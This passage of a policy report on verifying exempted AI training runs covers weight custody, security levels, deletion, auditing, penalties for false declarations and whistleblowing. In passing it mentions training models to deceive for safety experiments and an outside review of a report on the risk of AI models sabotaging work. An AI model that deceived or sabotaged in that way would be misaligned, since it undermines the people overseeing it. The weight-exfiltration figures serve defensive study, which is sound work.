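The simplest arrangement is for the developer to keep the weights. A medical developer needs them to provide its service, and storing them in one place limits the opportunities for theft. But the authority then has to rely on access logs and visits to find out whether the developer has made another copy.

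The authority could hold a copy as well. It could then repeat the evaluations years later with better methods, or compare the model with a suspected stolen version. The MIRI draft allows this by giving the authority the final model on request. However, as with training code, one break-in could release everything the authority had collected.

Article XIII of the draft in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is meant to separate testing from ownership. The authority's officials test models at its facilities or at monitored clusters. Governments may learn which tests the officials ran and receive a summary of the results, but they can't access models they did not train unless the owner agrees. The article covers models trained within the limits of Article IV, presumably including those trained under a carveout.

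The November version, by Scher and colleagues, has the same rule against sharing models, but it seems to conflict with the technical body's duty to share all the information it receives with the United States and China. If weights count as information, both governments would receive every model the authority requested. The specific rule should probably take priority, but an exemption ought to say so. Testing at the developer's own monitored cluster avoids the problem because the authority never takes a copy.

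Another option is to encrypt the weights and divide the key among several parties. A simple version uses a straight line:

y = k + mx

Here k is the secret key and m is a random number. Each party receives one point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore k, but a single point is consistent with every possible key. Real systems use the same idea with very large whole numbers.

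If the developer, its government and the authority each held one share of the key, and any two shares could unlock the model, the developer and its government could leave the authority out. Requiring all three shares would prevent this, but one lost or withheld share could then shut down a service that hospitals depend on. Baker and colleagues suggest that when a verification tool can also be used for enforcement, several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. Withholding a share would be such an action, so neither the authority nor a government should be able to cut off a hospital model alone.

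Key sharing protects weights in storage but not while they are in use. While the model runs, its decrypted weights must be in the chips' memory, where an administrator with enough access could copy them. Confidential computing, a chip security feature, would reduce this risk.

Finally, the developer could delete the weights when the permitted purpose is complete. This makes sense for a safety experiment, such as one in which researchers deliberately train a model to deceive, because the results matter more than the model. But a medical model's purpose continues for as long as doctors use it.

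For the example run, the best arrangement is probably for the developer to keep encrypted weights at declared sites and share the key with the authority and its government. The authority would test the model on site, and the developer would delete the intermediate checkpoints once the authority accepted the closing report.

### Security levels for weights

Whoever keeps the weights has to protect them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers each should stop. SL2 is mostly good ordinary practice. It includes moving all copies to a few monitored systems, but it does not protect against a company's own staff. The higher levels are more relevant to an exempted model.

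| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of measures | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Criminal groups, insiders | Several people approve sensitive access; staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage; hardware that limits the rate of outgoing data; a log of all physical access | 4 |
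| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely separate network; supervision of everyone who enters | 8 |

The levels are based partly on interviews with 32 experts, who disagreed more about the higher levels than the lower ones. Some thought that weights could not be secure unless a company limited access to perhaps a few dozen people at most. Others considered this unnecessary or unworkable.

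They also disagreed about limits on outgoing data. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to reconcile with normal work, while others thought they would be ineffective and seriously disruptive. The example model shows how both views could be right. A limit of 4 kilobytes per second would delay a thief for months, but it would allow only 1,000 tokens per second across all users. If a hospital service needed a limit 100 times higher, a thief could take the 16-bit weights in under three days, or the 4-bit version in about 17 hours.

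RAND assumes that frontier models take up terabytes, a size that makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. With output limited to 4 kilobytes per second, a 2-terabyte model would take almost 16 years to copy. The example model is 20 times smaller, so its developer would have to combine an output limit with other measures, such as a delay during which staff review large transfers.

An output limit also can't stop someone from using the model's answers to train another model. At 1,000 tokens per second, the service would produce about 32 billion tokens a year, which is plenty to teach a smaller model a narrow skill. RAND recommends limiting how many requests each user account can make.

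Good security at the main site doesn't prevent theft of the weights if a less secure copy exists elsewhere. If 200 hospitals ran the example model on their own computers, the custody declaration would have to list at least 200 more copies, and a thief could choose the hospital with the weakest protection. An exemption should therefore normally require the developer to run the model centrally and let hospitals send it questions.

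The right security level depends on what the model can do. According to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. If the example model is no more capable than those, a state has little reason to steal it, and SL3 would probably be enough. If the tests show a dangerous ability that public models lack, the authority could require SL4. The developer would have to prepare for that before training, since isolated storage and special hardware take time to install.

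SL5 was not achievable in 2024, and RAND expected that companies would need help from national security agencies to reach it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project to develop an SL5 standard, with over 50 participants from AI companies, chip providers, government and other fields. A run that starts in September 2027 should not depend on that standard. The authority should refuse any application for a run that would produce a model needing SL5 until a site can provide that protection.

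Protecting the weights also leaves the training method exposed, because an employee who leaves without taking any files may still know how to train the next model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that technical know-how is spread across code, documents and people, and that someone can pass on parts of it in a short conversation.

### Whether deletion can be proved

A developer can show that it has a file by producing it, but it has no equivalent way to show that no other copy exists. A signed statement that "all copies have been deleted" therefore doesn't prove deletion, though the developer could still be liable if the statement is false.

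Inspectors can verify the narrower claim that particular devices no longer hold the weights. The MIRI draft's procedure for destroying chips would also suit storage drives. Under the November version, officials supervise the destruction, use approved methods and record it in a certificate, and nobody may salvage or resell parts without permission. For the example run, inspectors could check the serial numbers of the 311 drives and watch a machine shred them, but they would first have to let the developer copy the 12 checkpoints it was allowed to keep.

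If the developer wanted to reuse the drives, inspectors could fill each one with their own random data and then read it all back. A 20-terabyte drive that correctly returns 20 terabytes of that data has no room left for checkpoints, unless it has hidden capacity. Writing and reading at 250 megabytes per second would take almost two days per drive, but inspectors could test many drives at once.

Destroying the encryption key is faster and covers more copies. If the weights have only ever left the chips in encrypted form, destroying every share of the key makes all stored copies unreadable, including any that nobody declared. The method fails if someone kept the key or copied the weights while they were decrypted. The SL5 measures therefore include a ban on backup systems for recovering keys, but without a backup, an accident could also destroy the model.

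All of these methods depend on records from before the deletion. The authority can be reasonably confident that no other copy exists only if encryption, access logs and limits on outgoing data were in place when the developer saved its first checkpoint. Custody duties should therefore begin on September 1, the first day of training. If they began with the closing report, the authority would know almost nothing about the first 91 days, when the developer made thousands of copies.

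The MIRI draft has a related gap in its rules for countries that leave the agreement. A departing country must give 12 months' notice and help the authority confirm that the country will be unable to train or use AI systems above the thresholds. Scher and colleagues specify that it must give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, but they don't mention weights. The country could therefore keep running an exempted model on a cluster of 16 H100s. An exemption could close this gap by requiring the developer to surrender or destroy its key shares before the withdrawal takes effect, although a government determined to keep the model would have a year to copy it.

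## Independent auditors of training declarations

The developer of an exempted run writes its own closing report and custody declaration. Before accepting them, the authority could require an opinion from an independent auditor, as investors expect for a listed company's accounts. The MIRI draft relies on government inspectors, so the role for private auditors is inferred from practice in other fields.

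### What an auditor would certify

An auditor who signs off on the example run could be certifying any of four things:

| What the auditor certifies | Evidence the auditor needs | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The filing is complete | The form and the developer's answers | Any of the figures |
| The figures match the records | Training logs, chip-hour accounts, invoices, settings files | The records, if the developer falsified them consistently |
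| The records match the hardware | Chip counts, independent meter readings, replayed segments | Anything the developer did on other chips |
| The model is safe | Tests of the model, its safeguards and the company's security | Abilities that the tests failed to bring out |

An auditor could certify in a day, without a site visit, that a filing is complete, because this only requires checking that nothing has been left out, not whether the true chip count is 512 or 1,024. Checking the figures against the records takes longer, because the auditor has to recalculate the declared 3.1 x 10^24 FLOP from the training logs. Checking the records against the hardware requires outside evidence, such as readings from the authority's own power meter.

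Certifying safety is harder still, because the auditor needs a definition of "safe" as well as accurate figures. For the example run, the auditor could defensibly conclude that no score on the agreed tests exceeded the stop limits, though this assumes the developer didn't rig the tests. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss this as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel cars had software that cut emissions when it detected a test.

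### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for AI audits. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* that Miles Brundage had just founded AVERI, a nonprofit, to promote such audits.

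| Level | Length | Main access | What it would probably miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | The model through an interface, some internal documents, statements by staff | Undisclosed runs and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Samples of training logs, compute records, some training data, staff interviews | Undisclosed runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
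| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, weights and training data, with continuous monitoring | Tampered chips or monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, so an opinion on a training declaration could cover little more than its completeness. At AAL-2, the auditor could compare the declared figures with the records. AAL-3 is the lowest level meant to support a claim that no undisclosed run exceeded an agreed size, and AAL-4 is meant to support such a claim even if the company is determined to cheat.

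In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026. They thought heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 possible late that year. A run that starts in September 2027 should therefore not depend on anything above AAL-2.

The planned training in the example run would cost about $4.2 million at $2 per chip-hour. An AAL-2 audit would add about a quarter to that, and a year at AAL-3 could cost as much as the training. The audit estimates are very uncertain, and they are for audits of a developer's systems and wider practices, so an audit of one declaration should be cheaper.

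However, a narrow audit can mislead, because an accurate finding about one model can give a false impression of the rest of the company. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company for this reason. The audit opinion should at least list the developer's other clusters and state whether the auditor examined them.

### Reviews and audits so far

Outside reviewers have mostly examined models and safety documents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk that its models would sabotage people's work. METR saw evaluation results, information about how Anthropic used the models, and descriptions of safeguards. It broadly agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. Outside reviewers also read drafts of OpenAI's risk assessment for gpt-oss and sent criticisms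 and recommendations. British and American government institutes tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed.

None of this amounts to checking a compute budget. According to Brundage and colleagues, the deepest access evaluators have had so far included the models' chains of thought, versions without safeguards, some internal documents and one staff interview. Evaluators rarely, if ever, received even basic documentation of the training, and for some claims they had only the company's word.

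Current rules do little to change this. Companies that sign the EU Code of Practice must use independent external evaluators, including after a model's release, but only if they can find qualified ones. These evaluators assess a model's risks, not the accuracy of a FLOP figure. Meta and the Chinese AI companies had not signed by January. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but it doesn't require an audit.

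US chip exports provide a closer precedent for auditing a training site. KAUST, a Saudi university, took ownership of 2,800 Nvidia GH200 chips in October 2025 under a US export licence, according to KAUST's *Top-ranked Arab university unveils Middle East's most powerful supercomputer* (2025). The Commerce Department approved the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal as the project's outside security consultant. According to Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying the Stack* (2026), the consultant is meant to have the access and expertise to verify compliance continuously and report on it. The controls include approving each research project, screening users, tracking hardware by serial number, and limiting the export of trained weights.

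The firm presents the project as a success but warns readers that it has an interest in the matter. Outsiders have little to compare its account with. The Commerce Department also made chip exports to two Gulf companies, G42 and Humain, conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urges the department to publish those requirements. An exemption authority should publish its audit requirements from the start, even if the individual reports stay confidential.

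Alvarez & Marsal estimate that a large AI project starting from scratch needs 12 to 36 months to set up the full system of controls. The system accounts for a single-digit percentage of the project's total cost, and the main constraint is a shortage of qualified people. A developer who applied for an exemption in June 2027 could not build such a system by September, so it would need a site that already had one.

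A separate US rule shows that a narrow certificate can still be useful. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of exports of H200-class chips to China only if the chips are independently tested. The laboratory chooses a sample from each shipment, tests it in the United States and confirms the declared specifications. It must have no financial interest in any party to the sale. Such a test could confirm the peak speed used in the compute formula, but not how the buyer will use the chips.

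### An audit of the example run

The developer would need an auditor by June 3, 2027, when it applies for the exemption, because an auditor who starts after training can't recover records that nobody kept. The contract would state which of the four things the auditor will certify and at what level of assurance. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that auditors register their tests and pass criteria before seeing any results, which makes it harder to adjust the standard afterwards.

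From September 1, the auditor would have access to the training logs, the cloud invoices, the cluster's job records and the staff. It could read sensitive material at the developer's offices on monitored computers, and different auditors would see different parts. The developer shouldn't be able to watch the safety tests, since it could then train the model on the questions. If the developer refused access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the missing evidence is unfavourable, as is established practice in financial auditing.

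The run would produce 128 x 91 = 11,648 daily server records. Software could compare all of them with the invoices, but a person would have to check some against outside evidence, such as camera recordings of repairs. How many to check depends on the smallest error that matters, which accountants call materiality. As with sampled documents, if 1% of the records are false, about 300 random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. But 1% of the cluster's time is enough for about 3 x 10^22 FLOP, three times the Monitored Threshold. To have the same chance of catching a hidden run of 10^22 FLOP, the auditor would have to check about 950 records.

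The auditor might send its draft findings to the developer on December 14, two weeks before the closing report is due. Suppose the draft lists one day's log as missing, and the developer finds the log and sends it with its reply. The auditor then compares the log with the power readings and with the checkpoint fingerprints that the developer filed that day. The final report should include both the reply and the auditor's response. An arbitrator could settle any remaining dispute without delaying the rest of the audit.

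The opinion itself could follow the four forms used in financial auditing:

- clean: the figures are accurate in all important respects
- qualified: they are accurate apart from a stated problem
- adverse: they are seriously wrong
- disclaimer: the auditor couldn't get enough evidence to judge

A clean opinion on the example run might state that the declared compute matches the training logs to within 2%, and that the auditor did not look for undeclared clusters. This wording matters because people often believe a financial audit guarantees there was no fraud, when auditors promise only reasonable assurance. Brundage and colleagues also cite evidence that financial audits improved when lead auditors had to sign their findings.

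An auditor who suspects fraud in an exempted run should report it directly to the authority, without waiting for the final report. Under US securities law, an auditor takes evidence of a serious illegal act to the company's board if managers fail to deal with it, and must inform the regulator if the board doesn't do so within one business day. In an exempted run, warning the developer first would give it time to copy the weights and delete logs. The audit contract must therefore not contain a confidentiality clause that prevents the auditor from reporting to the authority.

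### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after years of misleading accounts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved. Enron had paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so Andersen had a lot to lose by upsetting its client. Andersen was also auditing some work that it had helped design.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and required the lead partner on each audit to rotate after five years. It also barred a firm from auditing a company whose finance chief had worked on that audit in the previous year. Finally, the act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can punish them.

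These reforms reduced the conflicts, but companies still pay their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues note that PCAOB inspections have repeatedly found careless work and box-ticking. They want a body like the PCAOB for AI auditors, and at AAL-3 they would require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor.

In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026), which would itself face such reviews, proposes safeguards against developers shopping for lenient evaluators. Government agencies could rate evaluators and, in high-stakes cases, randomly assign the best ones to developers. A common industry fund could pay the evaluators. They would have to protect trade secrets, but could otherwise publish criticisms of a developer's risk report or conduct during the review.

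For exempted runs, the authority could maintain a list of accredited auditors, draw one at random for each application and pay the auditor from a fee charged to every applicant. Random selection would also provide most of the benefit of rotation, since a developer would rarely get the same auditor twice in a row. However, each new auditor would have to learn the developer's systems, and if the list were short, developers would often get the same auditors again.

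A limit on income from any one client would be harder to apply. In other fields the limit is typically 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A firm whose clients all paid the same would need at least ten clients to meet a 10% limit and seven to meet a 15% limit. There may not be that many frontier developers, so Brundage and colleagues think a higher limit might be necessary.

The ban on consulting is particularly important for the Gulf projects because Alvarez & Marsal want independent verifiers involved from the design stage onwards. Early involvement helps verifiers understand a site, but a firm that recommends a control and later certifies it has the same conflict of interest as Andersen. An authority could let auditors comment on a developer's design, but someone else should create it.

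Staff who move between auditors and developers create a similar problem, since an auditor may hope for a job at the company or still own its shares. The usual remedy is a waiting period, but that would shrink an already small pool of auditors, since at most a few hundred people seem to work full-time on independent evaluation of frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues suggest that former employees could do narrow technical work during that period without leading an audit. Lead auditors should own no direct stake in the company, and everyone else on the audit should disclose theirs.

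Auditors also need some legal protection. A small nonprofit auditor could not pay for the damage a dangerous model might cause, and a developer might sue it over an honest but unfavourable opinion. If auditors faced unlimited liability, they would probably avoid the riskiest runs. Blanket immunity would be worse, because it might leave nobody accountable for a careless audit. A reasonable rule would protect honest work that followed the authority's standards and leave auditors liable for negligence or fraud. The developer should remain liable for its own declaration even if the auditor approved it.

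### Private auditors or government inspectors

Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision, partly because governments struggle to hire and keep specialists. Their own staffing figures make the hiring argument less convincing, since the UK AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff, compared with roughly 21 to 50 employees at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research, another evaluation organisation. Anthropic would ideally like a government agency to be able to do all of this work, and thinks such an agency could eventually replace independent evaluators.

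Private auditors would cost governments less if developers paid the fees. They could also protect trade secrets better than the MIRI draft's inspectors, because a European developer could show its code to the auditor and have only the auditor's opinion sent to Washington and Beijing. But an auditor with several clients might carry ideas from one to another, and its home government might be able to demand its files.

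A rival state is unlikely to accept a private certificate on trust. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires chip-testing laboratories to be headquartered in the United States and excludes those under Chinese control. China could reasonably object to an American firm's opinion of an American AI laboratory for the same reason. Using a foreign auditor would also be difficult, since Chinese law restricts transfers of important data abroad and US export controls can limit what foreign nationals may see.

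AAL-4 is designed for this situation. It calls for several independently selected teams that share no equipment or suppliers, probably with government involvement and members from more than one country. Such auditors would not differ much from state inspectors.

For the example run, a private auditor could certify that the filing is complete and matches the records. American and Chinese inspectors would still check the hardware themselves and repeat part of the auditor's work. If they found an error that a competent auditor should have caught, the authority could withdraw the firm's accreditation and re-examine its other opinions.

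## Penalties for false, incomplete or late declarations

A wrong figure in a declaration may be a typing mistake or part of an attempt to hide a training run, and the penalty should depend on which. The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, requires each state to punish restricted research severely enough to deter it. It has no similar rule for a company that files false figures, so the scale below is inferred.

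| Wrong | Example | Evidence that points to it | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The software miscounts one restart | Small difference; the developer's own logs reveal it | Correction |
| Negligence | Nobody counts repeated data, so the token total is too low | No internal checks, or a warning that a manager ignored | Fine, closer supervision |
| Late filing | The October report arrives a week late | Date of receipt | Daily fine, then a halt to training |
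| Omission | The custody declaration leaves out a backup copy of the weights | The copy appears in the developer's other records | Depends on why it is missing |
| Deliberate falsehood | The developer halves its chip count | Altered logs, two sets of figures | Loss of the exemption, prosecution |
| Falsehood that hides a forbidden run | A second model trains on the same cluster | Missing chip-hours, undeclared weights | The same, plus loss of the chips |

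### How to tell a mistake from a lie

The FLOP total alone rarely shows whether a declaration is honest. If the authority's estimate is 1.5% above the declared figure and the margin of error is 2%, the two figures are consistent. The pattern of daily errors is more informative. If an honest developer's errors are random, it should understate its compute on about half of the 91 days of training, and the chance of it doing so on 70 days or more is less than one in a million. A badly calibrated counter would also produce such a pattern, so the pattern is evidence of bias but not of intent.

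Serial numbers, dates and fingerprints have no margin of error. If a log no longer matches the fingerprint the developer filed, somebody changed the log afterwards. Even then, investigators usually need messages and witnesses to find out who changed it and why.

They also need the power to demand those messages. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on September 29, 2026, as part of an investigation that covers the Hugging Face incident, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). An exemption could require the developer to keep its internal messages about the run for several years and produce them on request.

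### Penalties in current laws and bills

| Text | Status | Penalty | What it punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | In force | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | False information and breaches of the Act's other duties |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Up to $1 million per violation | False statements, missing documents, unreported incidents, breaches of the company's own safety framework |
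| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 1, 2027 | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Much the same as SB 53 |
| S. 2938 | Bill | At least $1 million a day | Refusing to take part in testing, withholding information, releasing a model without complying |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution of the company | The forbidden act, including attempts |

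The European rule covers negligent as well as intentional violations. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission must show a company its preliminary findings and hear its reply before fining it, and the EU's Court of Justice can then raise or lower the fine.

Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for a lie as for the breach it conceals, but other parts of the AI Act do not. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* lists fines of up to 7% of turnover or €35 million for prohibited uses of AI, and up to 1% or €7.5 million for giving authorities incorrect information. A company that has already broken the ban therefore risks little more by lying about it. The smaller fine also applies only to information supplied "in reply to a request", as quoted in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*. A moratorium should copy neither the lower maximum for lying nor the limit to requested information, since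 an exempted developer may have a forbidden run to hide and files declarations without waiting for a request.

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer who sincerely believed a careless estimate would fail the second condition. In the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the ban on false statements about risk applies to every developer that uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model, but the fine applies only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

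The RAISE Act has the same exception for good faith, according to the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened, so a company can't gain time by delaying a formal finding.

New York also has something close to a licence. Large developers may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) sets a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, for failing to file the statement or to correct false information in it.

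Both states reduced their penalties before finalizing their laws. The California Legislature cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York's original limits were $10 million and $30 million.

The two federal bills mainly penalise the forbidden act itself. S. 2938, before the US Senate, has no separate offence for false statements, though a court might treat a false answer as a failure to provide the information. A general federal law partly covers such statements, since it sets a penalty of up to five years in prison for knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency.

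The outline by Sanders and Casar doesn't mention false statements either, but it punishes attempts to "circumvent" the pause, which might include lying to obtain permission. The sponsors compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. They call the penalty for companies the "corporate death penalty", which Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI Superintelligence* describes as forced shutdown and legal dissolution.

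In an early dispute under SB 53, The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges that OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but did not do so for its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group could make this complaint because both the commitment and the missing assessments were supposed to be public. Outside groups might not be able to do the same for exempted training runs, because declarations about those runs might not be public.

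### Whether a fine would deter

A developer who weighs costs against gains will be deterred only if:

p x F > G

Here p is the chance that the authority detects and proves the falsehood, F is the fine, and G is the developer's gain from cheating.

Suppose the developer of the example run uses spare capacity to train a second, undeclared model, and expects to make $50 million from it. If the authority has a 50% chance of detecting this and a 60% chance of proving it once detected, p is 0.3. The fine would have to exceed $50 million / 0.3, or about $167 million. All these inputs are guesses, and p is the hardest to estimate because nobody knows how many hidden runs an authority would miss.

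SB 53 and the RAISE Act would not apply to a run this small, but the penalty amounts in the current texts can still be compared with the gain. The table assumes that the developer owns its chips and has a turnover of $200 million, which makes the EU maximum €15 million. It also assumes that the exempted medical model would earn $40 million a year for five years.

| Penalty | Cost to the developer | Expected cost at p = 0.3 |
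|---|---|---|
| SB 53, or a first violation of the RAISE Act | $1 million | $300,000 |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | €15 million | €4.5 million |
| S. 2938, minimum for 86 days | $86 million | $26 million |
| Loss of 1,024 chips | $32 million | $10 million |
| Loss of the exemption and the medical model | $200 million | $60 million |

Only the last penalty outweighs the gain by itself. The two state laws would not deter this developer even if detection were certain, and they would matter even less to a frontier company. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1 million on computing about every 13 minutes.

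Raising the fine to $167 million would not necessarily help. If the company's assets are worth $60 million, it can't pay more than that, so a larger fine has no further effect. Revoking the exemption avoids this problem by taking away future income, but it deters less when the developer expects little from the approved model or applied for the exemption mainly as cover.

Confiscating a developer's chips would probably harm it by more than the chips' price, because the authority must approve every chip transfer and the developer could not simply buy replacements. But many developers rent their chips, and confiscating those would punish a cloud provider that may have known nothing about the violation. The authority could instead bar the developer from renting chips, and confiscate the provider's chips only if the provider helped to hide the run.

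Fines on companies also have little effect on a manager who stands to earn a bonus from the hidden model and may have left before the case ends. A company can pay a manager's fine unless the law forbids it, but it can't serve the manager's prison sentence. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' accounts personally, and wilfully certifying false ones carries up to 20 years in prison. An exemption could require the chief executive to sign the compute total and the list of clusters. Otherwise, a company might have them signed by a junior employee who doesn't know enough to tell whether they are false.

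### Volkswagen's false emissions results

Volkswagen put its test-detecting software into about 11 million diesel cars worldwide. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University reported road measurements that didn't match the laboratory results.

For more than a year, Volkswagen told American regulators that technical faults explained why its diesel cars polluted more on the road than in laboratory tests, and it carried out a recall that did not solve the problem. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its diesel cars for the next model year. The threat to future sales worked after a year of questions had failed, which supports making revocation of the exemption the main penalty for an exempted developer.

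Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 to three crimes, including obstruction of justice and importing cars using false statements. It paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion and civil penalties of $1.5 billion. With buybacks, repairs and other claims, the diesel emissions scandal has cost it more than €30 billion. American courts sent two employees to prison, one for 40 months and the other for seven years.

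American law already allowed fines of up to $37,500 per car, or about $18 billion for the first 482,000 cars in the Volkswagen case. This did not deter the company, presumably because the people involved thought they were unlikely to be caught. For AI training runs, improving the chance of detection may therefore deter false declarations more effectively than raising the maximum penalty.

### Corrections and leniency

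California and New York both let developers amend an incident report when they learn more after filing. New York also penalizes developers for each day that false information in a disclosure statement goes uncorrected, which gives them a reason to fix it quickly.

Leniency goes further by reducing the penalty for a developer who admits a violation before the authority finds it. Suppose the normal fine is F and the discount for confessing is d. Confessing costs (1 - d) x F, while staying silent has an expected cost of p x F. The developer saves money by confessing only if:

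d > 1 - p

If the probability of detection, p, is 0.3, the discount for self-reporting must exceed 70%. The harder a violation is to detect, the larger the discount has to be. Under European competition law, the first member of a secret cartel to confess can escape the fine entirely.

Critics of harsh penalties argue that they discourage admissions. In this simple model, the size of the fine doesn't affect the decision to admit an error, because a larger fine makes silence more expensive too. The objection is much stronger for dissolution and long prison terms, which a law can't easily reduce by 70% for a company or person who comes forward. Harsh penalties can also stop information from reaching the people who file declarations. An engineer who fears prison over a miscounted restart may not tell a manager about it.

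In American aviation, a pilot who reports a violation to a NASA-run system within 10 days can usually avoid a penalty for it, unless it was deliberate or criminal. A similar rule for the example run might allow corrections without penalty for 30 days after the closing report, until January 27, 2028. The period should end early for any subject that inspectors ask about. Otherwise, a developer could file a false figure and correct it only if somebody noticed.

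A developer that confesses to a forbidden run should also have to give up what it gained, including the weights. Otherwise, it could deliberately carry out a forbidden run, confess, and keep the model by paying 30% of the fine.

### Whistleblowers

Employees can report things that no meter records, such as an instruction to leave a cluster off the chip register. They can also strengthen deterrence by raising the chance of detection. If nine people know about a hidden run and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 - 0.9^9, or 61%. However, their decisions are unlikely to be independent. Many Volkswagen employees were involved in its emissions-cheating software, yet outside researchers provided the evidence that started the case.

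The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would protect people who report falsified declarations. It covers employees, contractors, suppliers and officials, as well as family members put at risk by the report. States must prohibit retaliation and offer asylum, and confidentiality agreements can't block a report. A state that mistreats a whistleblower violates the agreement. Scher and colleagues consider this an improvement on nuclear safeguards, which don't protect informants from their own governments.

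SB 53 is narrower, and its new protections cover only employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An earlier version also covered contractors, but the legislature removed them. A technician who works for the cloud provider and notices undeclared servers would have to rely on other laws. The act shifts the burden of proof for covered employees. Once an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

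Anonymity offers little protection when only nine people have access to the weights. Financial rewards could compensate whistleblowers for some of the risk. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation would not meet that threshold. Scher and colleagues mention payment as an option but warn that states may see it as paying their citizens to defect. That concern is weaker when a government pays its own citizens to report a company's false filing.

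### Syria's incomplete declarations

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American military action after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, all of which had been destroyed by early 2016. But OPCW inspectors found traces of nerve agents that the declaration didn't explain. The government changed its account and amended the declaration at least 17 times, often after inspectors had presented new evidence.

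Each of Syria's amendments to its chemical weapons declaration could be explained as correcting an honest wartime oversight, but together they suggested concealment. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin in 2017. A moratorium authority should therefore record whether each correction came before or after a question from inspectors, and treat a series of corrections made after such questions as a violation in itself.

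The penalties came slowly. Russia and China vetoed sanctions in the UN Security Council in February 2017. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base that April, but it was responding to another sarin attack rather than to the faulty declaration. The convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, more than seven years after its first filing. The Syrian government fell in December 2024, and the OPCW said the following spring that it suspected there were more than 100 chemical weapons sites, about four times as many as Syria had declared.

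### From a disputed figure to the use of force

The MIRI draft gives a state five days to clarify a concern raised by another state, compared with up to 10 under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If that doesn't resolve the concern, the Executive Council can request documents, hold closed technical meetings or approve an inspection. If it finds a violation, it can impose more monitoring, require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware.

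States can also take Protective Actions without the Council's approval if they have credible evidence of a forbidden attempt to develop superintelligence and the action is necessary and proportionate. Milder measures normally come first, including trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

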